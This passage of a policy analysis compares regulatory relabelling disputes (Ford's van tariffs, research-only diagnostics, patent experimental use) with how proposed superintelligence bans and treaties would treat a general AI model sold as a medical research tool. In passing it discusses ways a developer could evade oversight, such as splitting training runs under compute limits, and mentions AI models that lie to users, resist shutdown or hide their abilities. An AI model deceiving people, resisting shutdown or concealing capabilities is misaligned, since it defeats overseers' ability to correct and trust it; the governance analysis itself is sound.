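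Officials in this case examined the product as well as the maker's description. They still had trouble because they measured features that a carmaker could add without changing how most people would use the vehicle. A capability-based definition of AI could have the same weakness if it relied on a few features that developers can easily adjust.

### Ford's temporary seats

Import duties give carmakers the opposite incentive. The United States charged 25% on cargo vans and 2.5% on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". On a van worth $20,000, the difference was $4,500.

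Ford began importing its Transit Connect from Turkey in 2009. All the vans arrived with rear seats, but Ford sold one version only as a two-seat cargo van. According to the Federal Circuit appeals court ruling in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), once these cargo vans had cleared customs, workers at the port removed the rear seats and covered the floor. The seats were then recycled or thrown away. They had no headrests and used cheaper fabric than the front seats. Customs officials found that removing them took less than a minute.

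In *HQ H220856* (2013), U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified Ford's imported vans with temporary seats as cargo vans. Staff at the Port of Baltimore called the seats a deliberate attempt to get around the higher duty on cargo vans, while Ford argued that a vehicle's classification should depend on its condition when it arrives.

A trade court accepted Ford's argument in 2017, reasoning that the rear seats counted as seats even if they were cheap, and that companies may design products to attract a lower duty. The Federal Circuit reversed the decision two years later. It agreed that the chassis, engine and doors resembled those of a passenger vehicle, but held that the words "principally designed" also required judges to consider intended use. Ford built the vans to order, and before building them it had already arranged to remove every rear seat. Its brochures advertised 129.6 cubic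 feet of cargo space, and its market research found that the van had little appeal for personal use.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's litigation page, *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*. In 2024, Ford agreed to pay $365 million in a settlement that also covered claims that it had understated the value of some vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*. Ford had imported more than 160,000 Transit Connects in just over four years (UPI, 2024). The company disputed the government's account and admitted no liability (The Financial Express, *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case*, 2024).

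Yew and colleagues attribute a similar scheme to Chrysler, but they appear to have combined the PT Cruiser's classification as a truck with the import dispute, which concerned Ford.

### Diagnostic products for research use only

Makers of diagnostic products can avoid most FDA requirements while a product is in the research phase if they label it "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." But a hospital laboratory can buy a chemical or gene chip with this label and use it in a test for patients.

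The FDA does not treat a research-only label as decisive. In June 2010 it wrote to Illumina, which makes equipment for reading DNA, about a gene chip that carried one. The agency objected that Illumina was knowingly supplying the chip to 23andMe and deCODE Genetics, which used it in genetic tests for consumers.

In guidance issued in 2013, the FDA applied its general test of intended use to research-only products. Under that test, advertising how well a product works on patients, or helping a laboratory validate a test for patients, is evidence of a diagnostic purpose. A 2011 draft had also told companies to stop selling these products to laboratories that they knew were using them for diagnosis, but the FDA dropped this from the final version. A supplier that sells to hospitals and offers no help with patient testing therefore runs less regulatory risk than one that helps them do it properly.

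The agency has had less control over the laboratories. For decades it generally chose not to enforce device rules against tests that a laboratory designs and uses itself. In 2024 it issued a rule to phase out this policy. It estimated then that about 1,200 laboratories offered roughly 80,000 such tests, not all of them made with research-only products. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, holding that the FDA lacked the authority to regulate these tests as devices.

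A research-only product can thus become part of patient care without the FDA reviewing the finished test. This is leakage if the supplier sold the product in good faith for research, and closer to relabelling if the supplier was counting on sales for patient testing. A separate federal law still gives patients some protection by setting quality standards for clinical laboratories.

### The experimental-use defence in patent law

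US courts have long recognised a narrow defence for people who use a patented invention only to experiment. Yew and colleagues mention that several defendants tried and failed to use this exemption for activities that brought in revenue. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), an appeals court ruled that a lower court had applied the defence too broadly, even though the university was doing genuine research.

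John Madey, a physicist, owned two patents covering equipment in a laser laboratory he ran at Duke. After Duke removed him as the laboratory's director, he resigned, and the university kept using the equipment. Madey sued for patent infringement. The trial court largely accepted Duke's argument that it was a non-profit institution using the equipment for research.

The Federal Circuit, which later decided Ford's case, read the defence much more narrowly, holding that it covers only use for amusement, idle curiosity or "strictly philosophical inquiry". Research that furthers an organisation's legitimate business does not qualify, even if the organisation makes no profit. A university's research projects further its business, which includes educating students and attracting grants and staff. The court sent the case back for reconsideration under this standard, and the Supreme Court declined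 to hear Duke's appeal in 2003.

Hardly any organised research could meet this standard, so the defence is hard for companies to abuse but rarely helps honest scientists. Congress had already created a more practical exemption in 1984 for work reasonably related to submitting information to the FDA. It lets generic drug makers, for example, run the necessary studies before a patent expires.

An equally strict reading of the AI Act's research exemption would exclude nearly all research at AI companies, though the Act's wording does not require that reading.

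### Whether the stated purpose was enough

In most of these disputes, the decision-maker examined more than the stated purpose:

| Case | Claimed purpose or category | What the decision-maker examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA II | Research | Sample sizes, catches and scientific output | Court rejected the permits |
| PT Cruiser | Truck | Seats and floor | Regulators accepted the category |
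| Transit Connect | Carrying passengers | Design, marketing and actual use | Appeals court rejected the claim |
| Research-only diagnostics | Research | The supplier's promotion, sales and support | FDA can disregard the label but has little control over laboratories |
| Duke's laser laboratory | Research | Whether the research served the university's business | Appeals court rejected a broad defence |

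The unsuccessful claims failed because someone with authority could examine conduct as well as words. When the test was a short list of physical features, as with the PT Cruiser, the carmaker could meet it openly. Similarly, in the FDA's dispute with WHOOP, a redesigned dial helped settle whether a blood pressure feature was medical.

Challenges also took time. Japan had been running research hunts for about 27 years when the court ruled. Ford's classification lasted nearly four years before customs officials rejected it in 2013, and the appeals court did not uphold their decision until 2019. These well-known disputes do not show how often companies misuse such labels, since many research permits and product labels are presumably accurate and never reach a court.

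### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Ford had to remove the rear seats from its vans before it could sell them for cargo, which left them unable to carry passengers in the back. A general-purpose model can serve the exempt and the prohibited purpose at the same time, without any modification. One copy might analyse a genome for a university while another writes software for a bank, and an inspector would find the same weights in both.

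Whaling is a closer comparison, because the same whale could supply both tissue for scientists and meat for sale. But judges could count the whales and ask how many the research needed, and a target of 850 looked excessive beside a catch of 103. An authority could similarly ask whether a biology laboratory needs a model that can also write contracts, but the developer could reasonably answer that reading, planning and programming are useful in biology too. It would therefore be difficult to show that the model was more general than the research required.

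Authorities could instead measure how people use the model. An AI company's records might show what share of requests were unrelated to science, which is more detail than customs officers usually have about how a van is used. These records would help enforce an exemption for particular uses. They would be less useful if the exemption covered the model itself, because a model used only for biology this year could do other work next year. There may also be no central record if the developer lets customers download the weights and run the model themselves.

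Remedies differ as well. The court could stop Japan's next hunt under the old permits, and Ford could pay the duties the government said it had avoided. If a court decided after several years that a model had never qualified for a research exemption, the developer would already have trained it. An order to delete the model might work if the developer held every copy, but it would do little about copies that others had downloaded.

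## How proposed superintelligence bans would treat a relabelled model

The main proposals to ban superintelligence would all stop developers from building or selling certain models. A ban on training would apply before a model exists, so nobody would have to recall it later. None of the proposals is in force, so the best way to see how they would treat a relabelled model is to apply their wording to an example.

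Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses another 5 × 10²² FLOP to train it on biology data. The company connects the model to protein databases and sells it as a tool for medical research. The biology training makes up about 0.1% of the total compute, and the model keeps its other abilities, as GPT-Rosalind did. This amount of compute is large but realistic. The *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

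The answer often depends on whether the company trained the general model before or after the ban began.

### The draft treaty

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The book's website has a draft treaty. Under Article I, governments that joined would agree not to develop superintelligence or permit activities that "materially advance" towards it.

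The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Officials could hardly test for that safely, so If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* uses training compute instead:

| Compute in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report to an international agency before starting |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, if it is post-training | Illegal |
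| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |

Post-training is any training that follows a model's initial training on large general datasets. *Article II*, from If Anyone Builds It, also counts all further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so a company could not avoid the lower limit that applies to post-training by calling a large modification something else.

If the company trained its general model after the treaty took effect, it would break the law. Training the model takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 50 times the limit. The limit covers any process that adjusts a model's parameters, whatever the model is for, so mixing biology data into the training from the start would make no difference.

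If the company had trained the general model earlier, Article IV would not stop it from using or selling the model, because the article restricts only training. The biology training would count as post-training and use half the permitted compute. The company would have to report this training beforehand and give the agency its code and supervised access to its data. It could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, though the agency could extend this deadline. The agency could also monitor the training and pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

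The company might try to avoid reporting by splitting the biology training into six runs, each below 10²² FLOP. The treaty's definition of a training run does not specify when several runs on the same model count as one. An official could reasonably add them together, but the company could plausibly argue that they are separate. The gap matters more for larger modifications, because twenty runs of 5 × 10²² FLOP, each under the post-training limit, add up to ten times that limit.

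Some relabelled products involve no further training. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-6 from its general model's existing weights, and adding new instructions or tools does not count as training under the treaty. The compute limits would therefore apply to such a product the same way as to the general model behind it.

The label could matter if the company asked for a carve-out, which the agency may authorise for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, "medical technology" and other activities. Two-thirds of the treaty's Executive Council would have to agree, and the agency's Director-General would have to consider the activity safe. A carve-out could permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or give smaller runs a presumption of approval.

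Article IV sets no upper limit on compute for these carve-outs and does not require the resulting model to be narrow. The council could therefore approve the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP model as medical technology. But the company would have to persuade officials before training it, whereas a company that relies on the EU AI Act's research exemption initially decides for itself whether it qualifies.

The carve-out also has a legitimate use, because a compute limit can ban narrow models. The European Commission gives the example of a model that only predicts weather or other physical systems and was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the treaty's limit. Without the carve-out, a model that only outlined tumours on scans would be illegal if its training took twice that much compute.

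### MIRI's longer agreement

MIRI researchers published a more detailed version in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the same compute limits but gives the United States and China more control. The two countries would be the first members of the Executive Council, and each could veto a carve-out.

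Their inspectors would also have to be physically present at the facility to approve, in writing, every training run above 10²² FLOP. Developers could use only training techniques from an approved list. The company in the example could therefore add biology training to an old model only if both inspectors agreed. Under the website's treaty, it might be able to proceed after 30 days without a response.

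Scher and his co-authors included the post-training limit mainly because of old models. They estimated that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of these, so governments could not prevent people from using them but might prevent large modifications.

Smaller modifications would be harder to detect. The agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips could perform 10²² FLOP of training in 7.3 days. At that rate, the biology training in the example would take about five weeks, if the model could run on so few chips, while training the original model would take about a century. Inspectors would therefore be much more likely to notice someone training a new general model than adapting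 an old one.

The agreement lists the same possible carve-outs as the website's treaty, including "medical technology". MIRI's summary says they are for "narrow safety or medical purposes", but the carve-out clause does not contain the word "narrow". Scher and his co-authors clearly want to allow narrow models and stop more capable general ones. A company with a general medical agent could still cite the clause's wording, although either government could refuse.

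The two texts differ more on research. Both restrict it because better algorithms would let developers build stronger models within the compute limits. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match the example model after about three and a half years.

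Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It* restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, with no exception for medical research. The longer agreement restricts AI research only if it would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Work on specific applications, including medical diagnostics and drug discovery, is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

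Suppose the company's researchers find a training method that makes the biology model better at planning experiments. They could truthfully call this drug discovery research, but the method would probably also help a model plan other projects, and then it would fail the agreement's condition. Officials would have to judge how well the method transfers, which is difficult because so much AI research also counts as ordinary science. The agreement provides for American and Chinese auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research, which could well include this company.

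The agreement would let people keep using existing AI services. In 2025, Scher and his co-authors did not think it obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They wrote that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people used it. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's AI research, which suggests that models may be close to that point or already past it.

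The label would matter more if governments controlled how models are used, because inspectors would have to tell medical research from AI research. Scher and his co-authors accept that monitoring the use of existing models is much harder than detecting the training of new ones.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that the full text was not yet available.

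Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two definitions of superintelligence. One covered AI that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The other covered any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks.

The phrase about modification would make relabelling much less useful. If the company told its model to answer only biology questions, it could restore the other abilities by deleting that instruction. Removing an ability through training might not be enough either, if someone could cheaply train it back in. The summary leaves unclear whether "easily" means easily for the developer, which has the weights and the chips, or for a customer who has neither.

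The US assault weapons ban of 1994 used similar wording. It covered magazines that held more than ten rounds or that someone could readily convert to hold more. An inspector could count the rounds a converted magazine held, but it is harder to count the domains in which a model matches people.

When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, Sanders' office published the bill's text and a new summary. In the press release, which Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, superintelligence now meant AI that "exceeds" human performance and capabilities "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The release did not mention systems that only match humans, or ones that someone could easily modify.

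This definition looks harder to meet. Axios reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the first announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals people across most fields. If he was right, the first definition might have covered Astra, and therefore GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights. OpenAI could reply that the second definition requires more than equalling people.

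A definition that leaves out easy modification could also help a relabelled model avoid a ban. A company might argue that a product that refuses all requests outside biology does not outperform people in most domains. An authority could answer that the model still has the other abilities, even if it refuses to use them. A court would apply the bill's own definition, which may be more precise than either summary.

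Neither summary mentions an exception for medicine or science, but this is only weak evidence that the bill has none, since short summaries can leave out exemptions. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". He may have meant that less advanced medical AI could continue, which would not require an exception.

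A biology label could even count against the model. Roll Call reported that the bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions. GPT-Rosalind-6's lower refusal rate on weapons-related questions suggests that a specialised biology model may be especially likely to help design biological weapons. If officials judged models by which requests they refuse, they might ban the biology version and allow the general one.

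In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar says that the bill also targets "recursive self-improvement", in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human involvement. A general agent sold to biologists might be able to do some of this work, whatever its customers used it for.

Training the model before the ban would not protect the company if the model met the definition, because the bill bans deployment as well as development. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist being shut down, from other advanced systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, had included systems that can resist being shut down in the ban itself.

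If the model were not superintelligent, the pause might still prevent the company from training a new model, depending on how the law defines advanced AI. Roll Call reported that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public.

The bill would punish attempts to "circumvent" the ban as well as violations of it, so choosing a medical label to avoid the ban might itself be an offence. Prosecutors would need evidence of the company's motive, such as internal messages, because a company that sells a model to drug researchers has an ordinary reason to call it medical. The penalties would be up to 20 years in prison for people and what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

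Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill's prospects in the Republican-controlled Congress as "long odds". President Trump opposes such limits and has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. A ban that defined "superintelligence" would still work, but one that relied on the word's ordinary meaning could cause confusion if the government used it for every chatbot.

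### Aguirre's definition and the Statement on Superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he is most concerned about systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is autonomous if it can act with little supervision, and general if it can handle many kinds of task. Intelligence here means how well it performs them.

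AlphaFold performs extremely well at one task but has little generality or autonomy. The example model would probably score high on performance, generality and autonomy, because it keeps its general abilities and an agent that plans biology research needs autonomy. Calling it a medical tool would not change any of these properties.

The company could reduce the model's autonomy by selling it without tools, so that it only answered questions. But a customer could restore much of that autonomy by connecting the model to other software. Lasting changes would probably have to be made to the model itself. Officials can learn what to test from Aguirre's definition, but they would still have to decide how much autonomy or generality is too much.

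The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is much less detailed. In a 2026 conference version of their report, Scher and colleagues describe it as a call, signed by tens of thousands of people, to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

These conditions concern superintelligence as a whole. If doctors agreed that a medical model gave safe advice, that would not be a consensus that people could control a system far more capable than themselves. The statement has no compute limit and leaves the legal details to others, so it does not determine whether the example model would be legal.

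### A clause exempting "AI for medical research"

If lawmakers added an exemption for "AI for medical research" to one of these bans, the company would probably claim that the exemption covers the whole model, because its customers use the model for medical research.

If officials accepted that, the company could train a new model 50 times over the treaty's limit without requesting a carve-out. It could also train a more capable model later under the same clause. The clause would cover the general training that produced most of the model's abilities, even though only 0.1% of the compute went to biology training.

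Officials could instead read the clause as exempting only the use of AI for medical research. A laboratory could then use an existing general model, but the company could not rely on the clause to train a new one. This reading fits the wording less well, because the clause exempts "AI" and does not mention use. It would also disappoint lawmakers who had hoped the exemption would lead to better medical models.

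Adding "solely" would prevent the company from selling the same model to banks, but officials would still have to check how people used the model, and it would already exist by the time they found a breach.

An authority could apply something like the whaling test and ask whether the research needs such a large model. The 0.1% figure would be useful evidence that the company had mainly built a general system. But the company could cite OpenAI's results, in which a newer general model improved biology scores far more than specialised training had.

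The proposals would treat the example model as follows:

| Proposal | General model trained after the ban | General model trained before the ban | Effect of the medical label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website's draft treaty | Illegal | Use continues; company must report the biology training | None without a carve-out |
| MIRI's longer agreement | Illegal | Use continues; biology training needs US and Chinese approval | May help with a carve-out or permission for research |
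| Sanders–Casar summaries | Depends on its abilities and the terms of the pause | Illegal to deploy if it meets the definition | No exception mentioned; biology abilities may count against it |
| Aguirre's definition | Depends on all three properties | Same | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Unclear | Unclear | No medical condition for lifting the ban |
| Hypothetical clause, covering the model | Exempt | Exempt | Decisive |
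| Hypothetical clause, covering only use | Illegal to train, if added to either treaty | Exempt while used for medical research | Matters for each use |

### Definitions based on outcomes

One objection to several of these proposals is that nobody can enforce a ban on AI that could destroy humanity. Developers would not know beforehand whether a model qualified, and only a catastrophe would prove that it did. A company's lawyers could argue that the ban does not cover any particular model. This uncertainty is especially serious in a criminal law, because people need to know what conduct could send them to prison.

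The treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so officials do not have to prove that an unauthorised model could destroy humanity. Scher and his co-authors use the same presumption. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but write that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it.

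Defining the ban by compute makes it easier to enforce but less accurate, since compute is only a rough guide to capability. The assault weapons ban similarly listed particular models and features, so officials could apply it, but some powerful hunting rifles without those features stayed legal.

Banning precursor characteristics is a compromise, because testers can at least look for specific abilities, but it may cover too much. Scher and his co-authors note that current models sometimes lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. If any capacity to deceive people were enough to trigger a ban, the Sanders–Casar bill might prohibit many existing chatbots, including medical ones. The new department would need a threshold, and companies would presumably argue over where to set it.

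A ban could use a compute limit to decide which training runs need approval, and capability tests to decide which finished models people may use. Relabelling would help a company very little, because neither step depends on what the company calls its product. Officials would still need to know how much compute the company had used, and whether the model was hiding its abilities or refusing to use them.

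### The cost to medicine

A ban would probably slow some medical progress. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", and expect it might have to last for decades. If biology tools improve mainly through newer general models, as the results for GPT-Rosalind suggest, stopping progress in general models would also slow the improvement of drug discovery tools.

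But those results are only test scores, and a drug still has to go through laboratory work and clinical trials. The loss to medicine might be modest at first, because researchers have not exhausted what existing models can do. Under either draft treaty, a laboratory could keep using an old model and adapt it within the post-training limit. It could also build new narrow predictors, many of which would need less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The loss would grow as the ban continued, especially if some diseases need much more capable general systems.

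Supporters of a ban think the danger justifies delaying some medical treatments. Scher and his co-authors argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and note that many experts put the risk at around that level. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller could reasonably give more weight to patients who might die because a treatment was delayed. An opponent might also doubt that a ban would work. If it failed, the world would lose the medical benefits without avoiding the danger.

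A medical exemption cannot fully resolve this disagreement. If it covers only narrow tools, medicine loses whatever more capable general models could have contributed, but if it also covers general models, developers can continue much of the work the ban is meant to stop. Medical tools and general models can also overlap. Microsoft, for example, used an ordinary general model to demonstrate the first version of its "medical superintelligence".

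### Lobbying for exemptions

Case-by-case exemptions are probably safer than a general exemption for medical research. Officials can examine the training plan, set conditions and refuse a particular company without changing the law. But companies can lobby officials about each decision, and a medical project is likely to attract public sympathy.

The longer agreement's vetoes would help, because a company in California that won over American officials could still face a refusal from China. But the two governments could also agree to accept each other's large medical models. Other members could not veto those models unless they joined the Executive Council.

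Companies could also try to change the categories. Both texts allow the officials in charge of research controls to modify the definition of restricted research when researchers or organisations request it. Honest scientists need some way to question a bad rule, but a large AI company could make many more requests than a hospital laboratory and support them with its own experts. The FDA's wellness policy shows that an agency can move a boundary quickly without a new law, although FDA officials did not face a veto from another country.

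The longer agreement lets the Director-General change the compute limits or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so a company that opposed a new limit would need only one of the two governments to withhold its support.

No AI developer appears to have publicly asked for a medical or scientific exemption from any of these proposals. Companies have had little reason to spend money seeking one while the Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass and no government has adopted either treaty. The Los Angeles Times reported that a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind had endorsed the bill, though the engineer said he was not speaking for his employer.
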